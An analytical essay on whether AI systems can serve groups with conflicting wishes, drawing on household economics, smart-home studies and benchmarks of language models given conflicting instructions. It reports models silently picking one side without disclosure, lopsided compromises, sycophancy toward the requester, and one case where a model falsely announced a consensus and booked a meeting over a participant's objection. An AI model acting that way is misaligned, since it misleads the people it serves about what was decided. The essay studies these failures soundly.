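One objection to both systems is that an agreement between simulated parties binds nobody. *Requirements Negotiation*, by Grünbacher and Seyff, defines the success-critical stakeholders as the people who can make agreements about requirements and ensure that those agreements are kept. An agent instructed to care about efficiency can, in a sense, make an agreement, but it cannot ensure that the agreement is kept. The clinic's manager never promised anything and can reject the result without breaking a commitment. Gilbert's theory leads to the same conclusion, since none of the staff has expressed readiness to be committed.

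In the ArgRE paper, Cheng and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether the agents' negotiations represent conflicts between real stakeholders, which would require experts to judge each project. They compare their evaluation to testing a constraint solver, where the tester takes the constraints as given. They say a stakeholder could inspect the graph and remove an attack they disagree with or add an argument, and the system would recalculate the result in under a second. They haven't yet tested this with practitioners.

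That answer is fair about the software, but it does not resolve the objection. Letting stakeholders edit the graph would help only if all of them edited it. If only the manager reviews it, the result is the manager's request with a more impressive justification. Stronger models would probably negotiate better than GPT-4o mini, and agents modeled on actual members might predict their wishes better than agents that represent abstract qualities, but neither change would give the agents authority to commit anyone.

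The systems could still be useful before a real conversation. A developer might run one on the manager's request, ignore the agreements and take the list of conflicts to the clinic. Even a wrong guess could prompt the doctor to say what the real problem is. QUARE leaves many conflicts open, which is an advantage here, provided that someone looks at the list before the priority weights settle everything on it.

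### Whether members still want what they agreed to

A group can reach agreement because its members have understood one another, because they are tired, or because one of them dislikes arguing. Counting agreements can't distinguish these cases. One way to find out which applies is to ask each member again later, preferably alone and after they have used the result.

Boehm's figures come closest to such a test, because they show whether clients liked an application once it existed and whether anyone used it. But each client gave one rating for a whole organization, so the ratings don't show whether a librarian who lost an argument in October had accepted the outcome by May. QUARE and ArgRE could not measure this because they had no members to ask.

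The designers of these methods recognize that agreements can become outdated. Grünbacher and Seyff include a stage after the negotiation in which the parties maintain their commitment and reopen agreements that new developments have made obsolete. Some negotiation software also checks whether a different deal would be better for one side without making the other worse off. Boehm's team experimented with programs that could reopen a negotiation when they detected a violation of an agreement. Such programs would find no violation if the page followed the agreement but the doctor no longer wanted it.

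People may change their minds for good reasons. Grünbacher and Seyff note that users often don't know exactly what they need, and that negotiation helps them learn. Someone who is still learning when the group reaches equilibrium may well learn more once the software is running. Researchers who found lower support after two months would therefore need to find out why. The doctor might have felt pressured into the agreement, or might have sincerely supported it before discovering how often the receptionist would knock to ask about new patients.

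## Household data and home studies: whether a family acts as one client

A parent who asks an AI assistant to "plan our spending for the month" probably hasn't consulted everyone in the family first. How much that matters depends partly on whether a family spends money as one person would. Economists can study this without interviews, using decades of records of what families buy.

### One utility function or two

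The older model, called *unitary*, treats a household as a single decision-maker with a single utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to whatever the household likes better. A couple chooses quantities of goods *q*, at prices *p*, to

maximize *U*(*q*), subject to *p* · *q* = *y*₁ + *y*₂

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the partners' incomes. Only the sum of the incomes appears, so it makes no difference which partner receives the money. Economists call this *income pooling*. Paul Samuelson justified the single function in 1956 as a consensus among family members, while Gary Becker later derived it from the preferences of one dominant member.

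Pierre-André Chiappori's *collective* model, from 1988, gives each partner a utility function of their own. It makes no assumption about how they bargain, only that they end up with an efficient result, meaning that no other affordable choice would be better for one without being worse for the other. Such a couple behaves as if it were trying to

maximize *μU*₁(*q*) + (1 − *μ*)*U*₂(*q*), subject to the same budget

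The weight *μ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the first partner's wishes count. It can depend on who controls the couple's resources.

Suppose a couple has £100 a week left after the bills, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of their own spending. The best split gives the first partner a share equal to their weight, *μ*, so equal weights mean £50 each. If the government moves a payment from the second partner's wages to the first partner's account, and this raises *μ* to 0.6, the split becomes £60 and £40, although the couple is no richer. A unitary household that prefers an even split would stay at £50 each.

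If control of a household's money shifts from one member to another while the total stays the same, the unitary model, which treats the family as one client, predicts no change in spending, while the collective model allows one. Before such a shift, nobody could tell which model fits the household.

Passing this test doesn't show that a couple agrees. A household in which Becker's dominant member decides everything would also pass. *Distributional effects in household models* analyses couples who don't cooperate, with each partner deciding separately how much to pay toward shared goods, and finds that they might pass too. In general, such partners either pay for different goods or overlap on at most one. If they overlap and £5 of income moves from one partner to the other, the first can pay £5 less toward the shared good and the second £5 more, so the household buys what it bought before.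 A family can therefore look like one client because its members want the same things, because one of them decides everything, or because each adjusts to what the other pays.

### When Britain moved a payment from fathers to mothers

To test whether a family acts as one client, economists need income to shift from one partner to the other for a reason unrelated to the couple. Comparing couples in which the woman earns more with couples in which she earns less would be a poor test, because a woman with a better-paid job may need to buy more clothes for work. A British reform in the late 1970s came close to providing the shift economists need.

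Before the UK introduced child benefit, families with children received a taxable weekly payment and a tax deduction. Child benefit merged the two into one tax-free payment, phased in over three years from 1977 (US Social Security Administration, *Children's Allowances in the United Kingdom*). The deduction had usually raised the father's take-home pay, but the new payment went to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, calculates that the money shifted from fathers to mothers was about 6% of an average family's spending.

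Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used the reform to test income pooling in 1997. Their data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which records what British households buy but usually not who uses it. Clothing is an exception because the survey lists men's, women's and children's clothes separately. In the 1970s, couples with two children spent about £1.60 on women's clothes, and about the same on children's, for every £1 on men's. Around the time of the reform, spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's. Lundberg and her colleagues took this as strong evidence against pooling, since the families' total income was not what had changed.

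They worked with grouped data, but Jennifer Ward-Batts later repeated the analysis on individual households and reached the same conclusion. Fisher reports that her estimates imply spending on women's clothes rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothes fell by 43%. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

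The 43% fall involved much less money than the 6% transfer, because men's clothes were a small part of household spending. Clothing and footwear took about 12% of these families' spending, and men's clothes were only about a quarter of that. The fall therefore amounts to roughly 1% of household spending, or about a fifth of the money transferred.

### Childless couples, labels and windfalls

Every family with children received the new benefit at about the same time, so anything else that changed in those years could also explain the shift. Childless couples can be used to check this, because the reform gave them nothing. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the 1997 analysis and found that childless couples had also increased their spending on women's clothes relative to men's. She explored several explanations but could not rule out either bargaining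 or pooling.

Ward-Batts replied in 2008 with evidence on a much wider range of goods. She found no similar shifts among childless married couples and concluded that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. Her case is the stronger of the two because she used household-level data and covered more goods, but the result depends too much on how researchers handle the comparison group to be the basis for a whole theory of the family.

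People may also treat money differently because of its name. Blow, Walker and Zhu (2007), in *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?*, discuss a Dutch study by Peter Kooreman, who argued that parents spend child benefit on children because it is labelled as money for children. The British reform changed the label as well as the recipient, replacing a line in the father's tax calculation with a payment called child benefit. The new label could explain why families bought more children's clothes, but it is harder to see why it would make them buy more clothes for women and fewer for men.

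Blow and her colleagues studied British families from 1980 to 2000, when mothers received child benefit in 99.1% of two-parent households but its value rose and fell with inflation and government policy. They estimated that parents spent as much as half of an extra pound of benefit on alcohol. The effect appeared only when the change was unexpected, and it was similar among single parents, who have no partner to bargain with. They concluded that parents keep spending on their children steady when income unexpectedly rises or falls, and adjust spending on themselves instead. A family can therefore treat one source of income differently from another without any struggle over who controls it, which weakens arguments that infer bargaining from spending patterns alone.

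### The same idea a generation later

A second reform let economists test the question again. Before 2003, low-income couples in work usually received their tax credits through the father's wages. Britain then split the credits and paid the part for children to the main carer, who was the woman in 87% of couples. Fisher compared spending before and after this change in 3,757 couples with children. He treated the quarter of households in which the man earned least as the most affected group and compared them with the middle half.

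| | 1970s reform (Ward-Batts) | 2003 reform (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|
| Women in paid work | 48% | 64% |
| Child payment as a share of household spending | 6% | 8% |
| Change in spending on women's clothes | +22% | +14.5% (not significant) |
| Change in spending on men's clothes | −43% | +4.7% (not significant) |

"Not significant" can mean that nothing changed or that the data were too noisy to show a change. Fisher's standard errors imply a 95% range for men's clothes from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 46%, which excludes a fall like the one in the 1970s. For women's clothes the range is from a fall of 11% to a rise of 47%, so an effect as large as Ward-Batts's is still quite possible.

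Fisher suggests that clothing had become less worth arguing about. It was much cheaper than before, and by 2003 low-income families often bought it at the supermarket with their food. If women already chose most of the clothes, paying them the credit would change little.

Other spending did change. Gambling fell by about 34%, and spending on home improvements rose sharply from an average of only £1.31 a week. Holiday spending also fell, though the evidence was clear only among the families most affected. Fisher proposes that a man who thinks the relationship might end would rather have a holiday now than a new kitchen he may not be there to use. That is plausible, but he had no direct evidence of what the men were thinking. He also tested 14 kinds of spending, so a few might have shown an effect by chance.

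Together, the two reforms give fairly good reason to doubt that families always act as one client. Which purchases change seems to depend on what a couple still disagrees about. The reforms don't support the rule that when women get more money, more is spent on their own consumption.

### Unequal results without unequal power

An observer might try to tell who has the power in a family by looking at who gets what. But Chiappori and Meghir (2014), in *Intrahousehold Inequality*, point out that studies of inequality often ignore how households divide their resources. One way to estimate the division is to work back from goods whose user is known. *Gender inequality in expenditure* (2025) uses men's and women's clothing to estimate the fraction of all adult spending that went to women in Great Britain from 1978 to 2019.

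Such a fraction still doesn't show why the money went where it did. Botha and Ribar (2020) applied a collective model to Australian survey data in which each partner reported financial hardships separately. Wives reported more hardships than husbands. From their estimates, Botha and Ribar attributed the difference to wives' weaker preferences for spending on necessities for themselves, and found no evidence that wives had less bargaining power.

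A mother who says she doesn't need a new coat may mean it, or she may have learned over many years that somebody else's needs come first. Both count as a preference in the model. An assistant that asked her what she wants from the family budget would also have difficulty telling them apart, even if it asked her separately and took her answer seriously.

### The person who sets up the smart home

A household member can control devices as well as money. Someone has to choose the thermostat, install it, connect it to an account and decide who else may use the app. Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington studied this in two projects published in 2019, one with Christine Geeng and one with Eric Zeng.

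In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner interviewed 18 people who lived with others in smart homes and sent them short questions during their daily lives. Most were the person who had pushed for the devices in their home. Whoever installed the devices continued to have an outsized role in selecting, controlling and repairing them. Other members could disagree with a setting, but they often depended on the installer to fix devices that stopped working. This gives the installer some of the power of an agenda setter, since the others mostly choose among options the installer has already arranged.

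The others in the household may well be glad that somebody else deals with the light bulbs. But as with the clinic's manager, that doesn't authorize the installer to decide how warm the house should be. A record of who owns the account can't show whether anyone has given the installer that authority.

Zeng and Roesner built an app to give the other members more control. It could restrict a device to people who were at home, require a supervising member to be nearby, and notify the household when somebody changed something. Seven households tried it for a month but rarely used the restrictions, mostly because their members trusted one another. Notifications suit such homes better than restrictions, because a person who learns that someone has turned down the heating can raise it with them.

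Both samples probably understate conflict. Geeng and Roesner's participants voiced few concerns about privacy from one another, and the researchers thought this might be because of whom they had recruited. People who are proud of their own smart home are not the best people to ask about living in someone else's. Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied homes that were generally free of hostility, so their results don't apply to a home in which one partner uses the devices to watch or control the other.

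Defaults matter as much as permissions. *Gender targeted transfers by default* (2023) describes a Swedish reform after which parents who lived together were each entitled to half of the child allowance, whatever the child's date of birth. But the payment was split by default only for children born after 1 March. Two couples with the same rights could therefore receive the money differently because neither had changed the default. An assistant that obeys whoever created the account leaves a household in a similar position, even if everyone in it is free to ask for access.

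### Planning for three people at once

Spending records can show that control over money changes what a family gets, and the smart-home studies show who tends to configure its devices. None of this research involved an AI system that had to interpret a family's request. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) comes closer, with an assistant that plans for several people at once and explains the conflicts it finds.

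Each user first writes down their schedule and preferences. One language-model agent breaks a planning request into smaller questions, a second searches the stored documents for answers, and a third writes the plan, resolves conflicts and explains which rules it considered. Users can then ask questions or request changes. All the agents ran on GPT-4, first released in 2023.

Lee and her co-authors tested the three-agent system in three invented settings: an office with shared meeting rooms, a care home with a robot, and a house shared by three people who wanted different temperatures. Each setting had 60 rules, which produced 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 chatbot found about half the relevant preferences in the weaker cases and resolved as few as 30% of the conflicts. The three-agent system did significantly better in every setting. Current models would probably miss far fewer rules, but the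 comparison shows why retrieval matters. An assistant can't notice that one housemate's limit of 70 degrees conflicts with another's wish for 80 if it has read only one of those preferences.

A planner also needs a way to choose between conflicting requests. The office gave client meetings priority over brainstorming, which its staff might well accept. The care home served residents in alphabetical order of first name, so Alice would always come before Walter, whatever either needed. In the shared house, the housemates were supposed to settle conflicts by discussion. The planner's printed instructions for that setting include a normal temperature of 70 degrees that everyone had accepted, but no step in which the housemates talk. The researchers scored the plans against a solution written by the person who designed the scenarios. There were no real housemates to ask, so a high score means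 that the system followed the designer's idea of a good resolution.

For the user study, Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 20 to 56 through university mailing lists. In sessions of about an hour, each worked alone on two of the three settings and made weekly plans for three imaginary users. If the settings were evenly spread, about eight people planned for the shared house. They saw all the imaginary users' preferences, but no participant learned anything about a person they lived with or had to face that person afterwards.

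They mostly used the information to check the system's work. Four compared its plans with the full list of rules to see how it had reached them. Several asked follow-up questions, and seven valued being able to correct the plan as needs changed. Seven ran into failures, such as missed rules or conflicts resolved inconsistently. One complained, "Sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's". The roommate was fictional, but one would expect the same complaint in a real house, where the roommate might not have seen the plan.

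Ten of the 12 thought AI was suited to finding and resolving conflicts, because people find this tiring and unpleasant. One liked that the system would prevent "unnecessary arguments". Using AI to find conflicts is easier to welcome than using it to resolve them. If real housemates let the planner do both, they may never talk and discover that one is worried about the bill and another is cold because of a draught that a £10 strip of foam would fix.

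Another participant wanted to check the system's choices to be sure they were "the best choice for all of us". That is careful, but it leaves one person, like the clinic's manager, approving a plan for people who haven't seen it. Lee and her colleagues recommend more user involvement and better ways to verify a plan. A stronger trial would recruit whole households, show each member the plan separately, and record whether they objected to the same parts.

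## Tests of language models given conflicting instructions

Suppose the clinic's manager pastes the other two members' wishes into the prompt before asking a language model to design the booking page. The prompt now includes requests for instant confirmation, approval of every booking and protected hours, with no order of priority. The model could point out that the first two conflict, ask who decides, or pick one without saying so. Several research groups have tested how models handle somewhat similar prompts. Their tests are easier than the clinic's original request in one respect, because the model is nearly always given both sides of the conflict, while the manager's first message contained only one.

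### Two personas with equal authority

*Silent Arbitration* is the most direct test of instructions with equal standing. The researchers wrote eight pairs of opposed personas, which are descriptions of a character for the model to adopt. One pair is a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Other pairs set a risk-taker against a risk-avoider, a supportive ally against a critic, and an analyst who reports every figure against an explainer who leaves figures out. Each prompt assigned the model both personas in a pair and gave neither priority.

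Five small to mid-sized models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI then carried out 20 ordinary tasks for each pair, half of them written to draw out one persona and half the other. Three wordings of the prompt, both orders of the personas and three attempts at each task gave about 14,400 answers, less some failed requests. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the two personas in each pair could be satisfied together. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled all the answers.

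The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of their answers when asked directly, but stated it in only 22% of their answers when doing the tasks. Another 36% of task answers mentioned some tension without calling the personas incompatible, and 42% gave no sign of a problem. The researchers call this silent arbitration, which means resolving a conflict between instructions without telling anyone about it.

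The 72% was counted more leniently than the 22%. The direct check counted answers that called the personas incompatible or merely "in tension", while the 22% for the tasks excluded answers that only noted a tension. Including those answers would raise the 22% to 58%, so the gap is probably smaller than it first looks. The other 42% of task answers gave no hint of a conflict.

The prompts may also have discouraged the model from pointing out the conflict. They instructed it to answer as a single person or from a single identity, and someone playing a role seldom stops to explain that the role makes no sense. A model designing a booking page doesn't have that reason to leave a conflict unmentioned.

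### Compromises that lean to one side

Of the task answers, 45% argued from one persona's side, even if they mentioned the other. Another 30% were compromises, and 23% spoke for each side in turn. The remaining 2% declined to answer or asked the user which persona to follow. At most 2% of the answers therefore asked the user, which is probably what the clinic would want.

Over all eight pairs, the first and second personas dominated about equally often, but there were large differences within individual pairs. In the pair of buyer and seller, the buyer dominated 48% of the answers and the seller 14%. The plain-speaking explainer dominated 22%, and the analyst almost none.

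To find out whether the compromises were balanced, the researchers scored the direction of each answer separately from its form. On their scale, −2 means fully on the first persona's side and +2 means fully on the second's. They checked the scale by giving the models one persona at a time. The average scores for opposed personas were between 2.58 and 3.76 points apart, out of a possible 4, so the scale separates them.

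An answer that blends the buyer's and the seller's arguments but ends up near the buyer's price is a compromise in form, with a score of perhaps −1. Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% were off the midpoint. Of the compromises between buyer and seller, 62% leaned toward the buyer. Of those between analyst and explainer, 45% leaned toward plain language and 2% toward figures. When a second model, GLM-5.2, labelled the same answers, it placed 54% of compromises off the midpoint. The share therefore depends a good deal on the judge, but lopsided compromises were common with both.

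An uneven compromise can be fair. Suppose the clinic's page confirms returning patients at once and holds new ones for approval, and nine patients in ten are returning. That is much closer to what the manager wanted, but the receptionist may be content because new patients make most of the mistakes. The unevenness becomes a problem when nobody mentions it, because the receptionist then sees what looks like a compromise and has no reason to ask who gave up more.

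These personas are very different from the clinic's staff. Nobody can consult a persona or offer it something in return, and each is far more extreme than a real colleague. One, for instance, is "relentlessly helpful" and never hedges. The researchers limit their claims to five fairly small models and single prompts in English.

### How the wording hides a disagreement

The same study shows that the way a prompt introduces two sides affects how visible their conflict remains. The researchers used three wordings:

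- *Joined*: "You are both" a buyer and a seller, followed by the two descriptions.
- *Listed*: the model holds two personas, and each description has its own heading, such as "As a seller".
- *Fused*: the two descriptions run together as one person's traits, without the names.

The listed wording produced more answers that treated the two sides separately, and the fused wording produced more answers in which one side dominated. The total variation distance between two wordings is the share of one wording's answers that would have to change label to match the other's mix of labels. It averaged 0.283 between the three wordings, or about 28 answers in 100. Small changes to the joined wording, such as replacing "both" with "as well as", gave a distance of only 0.032.

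If this carries over to groups, the manager's wording matters. "The manager wants instant confirmation and the receptionist wants to approve each booking" resembles the listed wording, while "We want bookings confirmed instantly and checked carefully" resembles the fused one. People tend to write the second way on behalf of a team, and a model that receives that version may be more likely to build one half of it without comment.

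However, naming each person's wish would not necessarily make the result more even, because changing the wording affected the average direction of the answers much less than their form. The receptionist might get a paragraph about approval and still end up with a page that confirms everything instantly.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

The models may not mention the conflict because they fail to detect it. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *ConInstruct* with instructions that contradict themselves, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences that later asks for at least ten. They first asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict and scored the replies with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 87.3% and the older GPT-4o scored 84.9%, while guessing would score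 about 49%.

The models behaved differently when they had to carry out the instruction. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote its answer without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user about a conflict in only 45% of cases: in 36% it asked for clarification, and in 9% it made its own choice and said so. With five or six conflicts, it asked for clarification in 83% of cases. The models were least likely to mention conflicts when there were only a few, and a clinic's request may well contain just one that matters.

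Telling a model to look for conflicts and ask about them helps, but it also leads to unnecessary questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions that contained one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of the instructions that contained none. If 10 of every 100 requests had a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about nearly all of those 10 and roughly 36 of the other 90. Almost four in five of its questions would then be unnecessary, and a busy manager would probably soon stop reading them.

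In these instructions, one person has contradicted themselves and can resolve the contradiction, so He and colleagues reasonably treat asking the user as the best response. At the clinic, the manager's answer would clarify only what the manager means. A high score on this test would show that a model can find contradictions in a text, but not that it would ask who else they involve.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found even less disclosure in a much larger test, WhoWins. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The conflicts come from the work of AI agents, which receive instructions from five sources: the operator who set up the agent, a configuration file, the user, the output of a program, and a note saved from an earlier session. In one scenario, the instructions from the five sources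 each require a different way of writing the names in a data file, and a reply can follow only one. A program checked which instruction each reply followed, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

When two lines conflicted, no model that Laddha and colleagues tested flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the lines. They counted these cases with a program that searched for fixed phrases, so it may have missed unusual wording. The figure also excludes replies that followed neither line, which would normally include those in which the model stopped to ask for clarification. It is good evidence that models rarely mention the other line when they follow one, but weaker evidence about how often they ask.

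The sources in WhoWins aren't people, either. An agent that ignores a configuration file breaks a rule, but it doesn't let down a colleague who cares how the agent names its data and has to keep working with the user.

### Which side wins

A model that picks a side without comment may be guided by the roles that the chat format assigns to messages. OpenAI's published rules rank developer messages above user messages, and Laddha and colleagues tested whether open models follow this ranking. In decided conflicts between an operator's instruction that came first and later lines, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction 63% or 76% of the time, depending on the model's size. Alibaba's Qwen models followed it between 6% and 42% of the time. The ranking apparently has little effect unless a company trains its model to follow it.

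Models may also be guided by wording that suggests social rank. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) put two incompatible requirements into one message, such as answering in English and answering in French. They attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. In other versions, the sources were an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. The table shows how often replies met the higher-ranking source's requirement, counting only replies that met exactly one of the two.

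| Higher-ranking source | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message, over user message | 47.5% | 23.6% | 14.4% |
| CEO, over intern | 70.0% | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| *Nature*, over personal blog | 73.2% | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| Majority, over minority | 77.8% | 62.0% | 65.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more strongly than message roles do. The table supports this only in part. The researchers swapped which requirement the CEO made and which came first, so a model that ignored the cue would follow the CEO about 50% of the time. "CEO requires" clearly affected GPT-4o mini but hardly affected Qwen, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about two times in three. Only the majority cue worked on all three models.

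That result is relevant to requesters who claim to speak for everyone. When the manager writes "we all want instant confirmation", the model cannot check the claim, and these figures suggest that it could influence the model's response. The evidence is indirect, because the majority in the test consisted of surveyed experts and the requirements were about the form of the text. The test also did not measure whether models tend to side with the user in a dispute, since neither the CEO nor the intern was the user.

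All six models that Geng and colleagues tested also tended to use lower case rather than capitals and to write more sentences rather than fewer, whichever requirement was supposed to take priority. The tendency toward plain language in *Silent Arbitration* may have a similar origin. If most booking pages in a model's training data confirm appointments at once, the model will tend to favor the manager's wish over the receptionist's, even though nobody at the clinic chose that.

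### When the prompt supplies a ranking

A clinic could avoid all this by telling the model how much each person's wishes count. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, first released in April 2026 and since revised, gives a formula for an agent that serves *N* users. The agent should choose the action *a* that will

maximize *w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

from among the actions that the rules allow. As in the collective model of household spending, each *U* is one person's utility function and each *w* is that person's weight. The rules can say whose requests come first and who may see which information.

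Suppose the clinic's members rate two versions of the page out of ten:

| | Manager | Receptionist | Doctor | Total, equal weights | Total, manager counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant confirmation | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 28 |
| Approval of each booking | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 23 |

Approval wins by a point if all members' ratings have equal weight, but instant confirmation wins easily if the manager's count double. The formula doesn't determine which weights the clinic should use, and its members disagree mostly about that choice. Economists try to infer such weights from what a couple buys, but an agent needs them before it acts. The agent also needs a rating from every member, and the doctor can't give one for late cancellations.

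The researchers acknowledge this. They treat the weights as something that people supply from outside, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests whether models comply with rules that somebody has already set. It has three tasks:

- *Following instructions*: between two and ten users, each with an authority level, send requests that may conflict. The model has to choose the right ones and carry them out.
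- *Controlling access*: the model guards a resource such as a salary database. It should answer the people on a list and refuse everyone else, including those who falsely claim permission.
- *Arranging a meeting*: the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, sometimes without knowing their availability until it asks.

The revised version covers 26 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest and, for comparison, GPT-4o mini from 2024.

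| | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorized users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |

Three of these models have close to perfect scores in the first column, but the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle a group that hasn't settled what it wants. The prompt for carrying out requests instructs the model to put the user with higher authority first in any conflict, and the choosing task relies on the same ranking. Each conflict therefore has a correct answer. If the manager had level 6 and the receptionist level 2, instant confirmation would be right and approval wrong. But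 at the clinic, nobody has agreed that the manager outranks the receptionist on this question. A model that asked whether they had would score nothing, because the benchmark gives no credit for replies outside the required format. The researchers describe their fixed hierarchy as a testing device, not a recommendation, and they want authority to come from explicit policies that users can contest.

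Models don't always apply a ranking correctly even when they have one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out requests fell from 94.2% when users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 86% to 62%. In WhoWins, Laddha and colleagues labelled two lines with priority numbers and stated that the lower number wins, but no model reliably followed the lower-numbered line in at least 95% of usable replies.

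The disagreement itself may not cause the drop on Muses-Bench. The researchers reran the conflict scenarios for four models with only one top-ranking user's request left in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3 30B and 6 for GPT-4o mini, did not clearly change for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the conflict scenarios may simply contain harder requests.

Job titles can also interfere with how a model applies the ranking. In one variant, the user with the most junior title usually had the most authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, while three other models were unaffected. A clinic that puts its receptionist in charge of bookings might have to check that the model follows the receptionist's instructions on bookings over those of senior staff.

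#### Arranging a meeting

The meeting task is the most similar to the clinic's situation, because no participant outranks the others and the model may have to ask for information it lacks. It was the hardest task for most of the models. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of cases when everyone gave their availability at the start, and in 75.0% when some constraints emerged only later.

In one failure, Llama 3 70B, an older model, announced a consensus that did not exist, as a hurried requester might. It had proposed meeting on Wednesday at 10:30, and a participant named Rupert had replied that this was impossible because he had to maintain a critical system. The model told Rupert that the time worked for him too and booked the meeting. Anyone who saw only the final message would believe that the group had agreed.

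In another test, a single organizer who had everyone's calendar spoke for the group. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for the four models tested. Models evidently work better with one spokesperson than with several people. But this organizer knew every participant's constraints exactly, whereas the clinic's manager doesn't know about the doctor's protected hours. With a spokesperson like the manager, the model might reach an answer just as easily but get it wrong.

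Another language model simulated the participants in these meetings, and success rates fell, in some cases by more than 20 points, when a weaker model took its place. The participants' calendars also existed before the conversation started, whereas a group member may not have formed a view by then.

### Why the order of instructions has different effects

If a model favours whichever wish comes first or last, the manager can influence the result by choosing the order in which to paste the wishes, much as an agenda setter can by choosing the order of votes. The studies' findings conflict on whether this would work.

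| | Where the conflicting texts stood | Which one did better |
|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues | In one message, both before the task | The first, in 72–95% of decided replies |
| Laddha and colleagues | In two messages, both before the task | The first in 23–63%, and more often the later |
| He and colleagues | In one long instruction | The later |
| *Silent Arbitration* | In one system prompt | The first, in 52.5% of answers that leaned |
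| Geng and colleagues | In one message, with social cues | Little difference |

In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o met a conflicting requirement added at the end of an instruction in 43% of cases and the original requirement in 44%. When the new requirement came before the original, the figures were 24% and 65%. GPT-4o met each requirement more often when it came later, but it did not always follow the later one.

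The position of the task may explain part of the contrast. In WhoWins, both conflicting lines came before the task when they shared a message with it. In the tests by He and colleagues, the new requirement usually came after the task and all the other requirements, where it could look like a correction. Laddha and colleagues suggest this explanation. On the Qwen 3 models, they found that the success rate of a later line in a separate message fell by 17 to 29 points when both lines came before the task.

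When conflicting instructions arrive in separate messages, a model could also take the second as a correction of the first. In an ordinary chat, a user who sends a second, incompatible instruction has usually changed their mind, so a model trained on such chats would learn to follow the newer one. OpenAI's rule for messages at the same level also gives the newer instruction precedence.

*Silent Arbitration* found almost no average effect of order, partly because effects in opposite directions largely cancelled out over its eight pairs of personas. Putting the buyer before the seller moved the average answer 0.83 points toward the buyer on the five-point scale, but for the deontologist, who judges acts by rules, and the utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences, the later persona gained. The studies also used different models, and none varied the position of the task, the type of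 instruction and the model together, so these explanations remain tentative.

Results for two conflicting wishes also don't show which one a model will follow when there are three. Laddha and colleagues point out that two models can favour the same instruction in every pair and still follow different ones when three conflict. Even when the researchers knew which sources conflicted and in what order, their best guess at which of three or five instructions a model would follow was right for only 44% to 70% of replies, depending on the model.

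The clinic's manager can check the request for order effects by pasting the three wishes in a different order, running each version several times, and comparing the pages. If some pages confirm bookings at once and others hold them for approval, the clinic hasn't decided how to handle bookings and the request leaves that decision to the model.

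## Whether AI systems favour the person making the request: tests and product rules

If a model favours its user, and the clinic's manager is the one typing the prompt, the booking page may lean toward the manager's wish for instant confirmation, regardless of the order in which the prompt lists the three wishes or how fairly it describes the other two. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with its user, or takes their side, more than the content warrants. Sycophancy is hard to detect in a single booking page, because a model with input only from the manager will build the page the manager wants whether it is sycophantic or not.

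### Whom a product treats as the user

Most chatbot conversations have one user, so nobody has to decide which user the conversation belongs to. ChatGPT's group chats are an exception. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced them in November, first as a trial in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, then a week later for all logged-in users. A member can share a link with up to 20 people. ChatGPT follows the discussion and decides when to reply, though any member can call on it by name.

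The subscription of the person ChatGPT is answering still determines which models are available for the reply, and the reply counts toward that person's usage limit. If the manager has a paid plan and the receptionist a free one, the same question about approval may go to a stronger model when the manager asks it.

These rules allocate computing power and don't give the manager's wishes more weight. The announcement includes no rule for members who want different things, although OpenAI recommends group chats for finding a restaurant that suits everyone and for settling a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". If one participant is under 18, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everybody. ChatGPT also leaves members' personal memories out of group chats. That protects the doctor's privacy, but ChatGPT won't have information about the protected hours unless the doctor mentions them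 in the chat.

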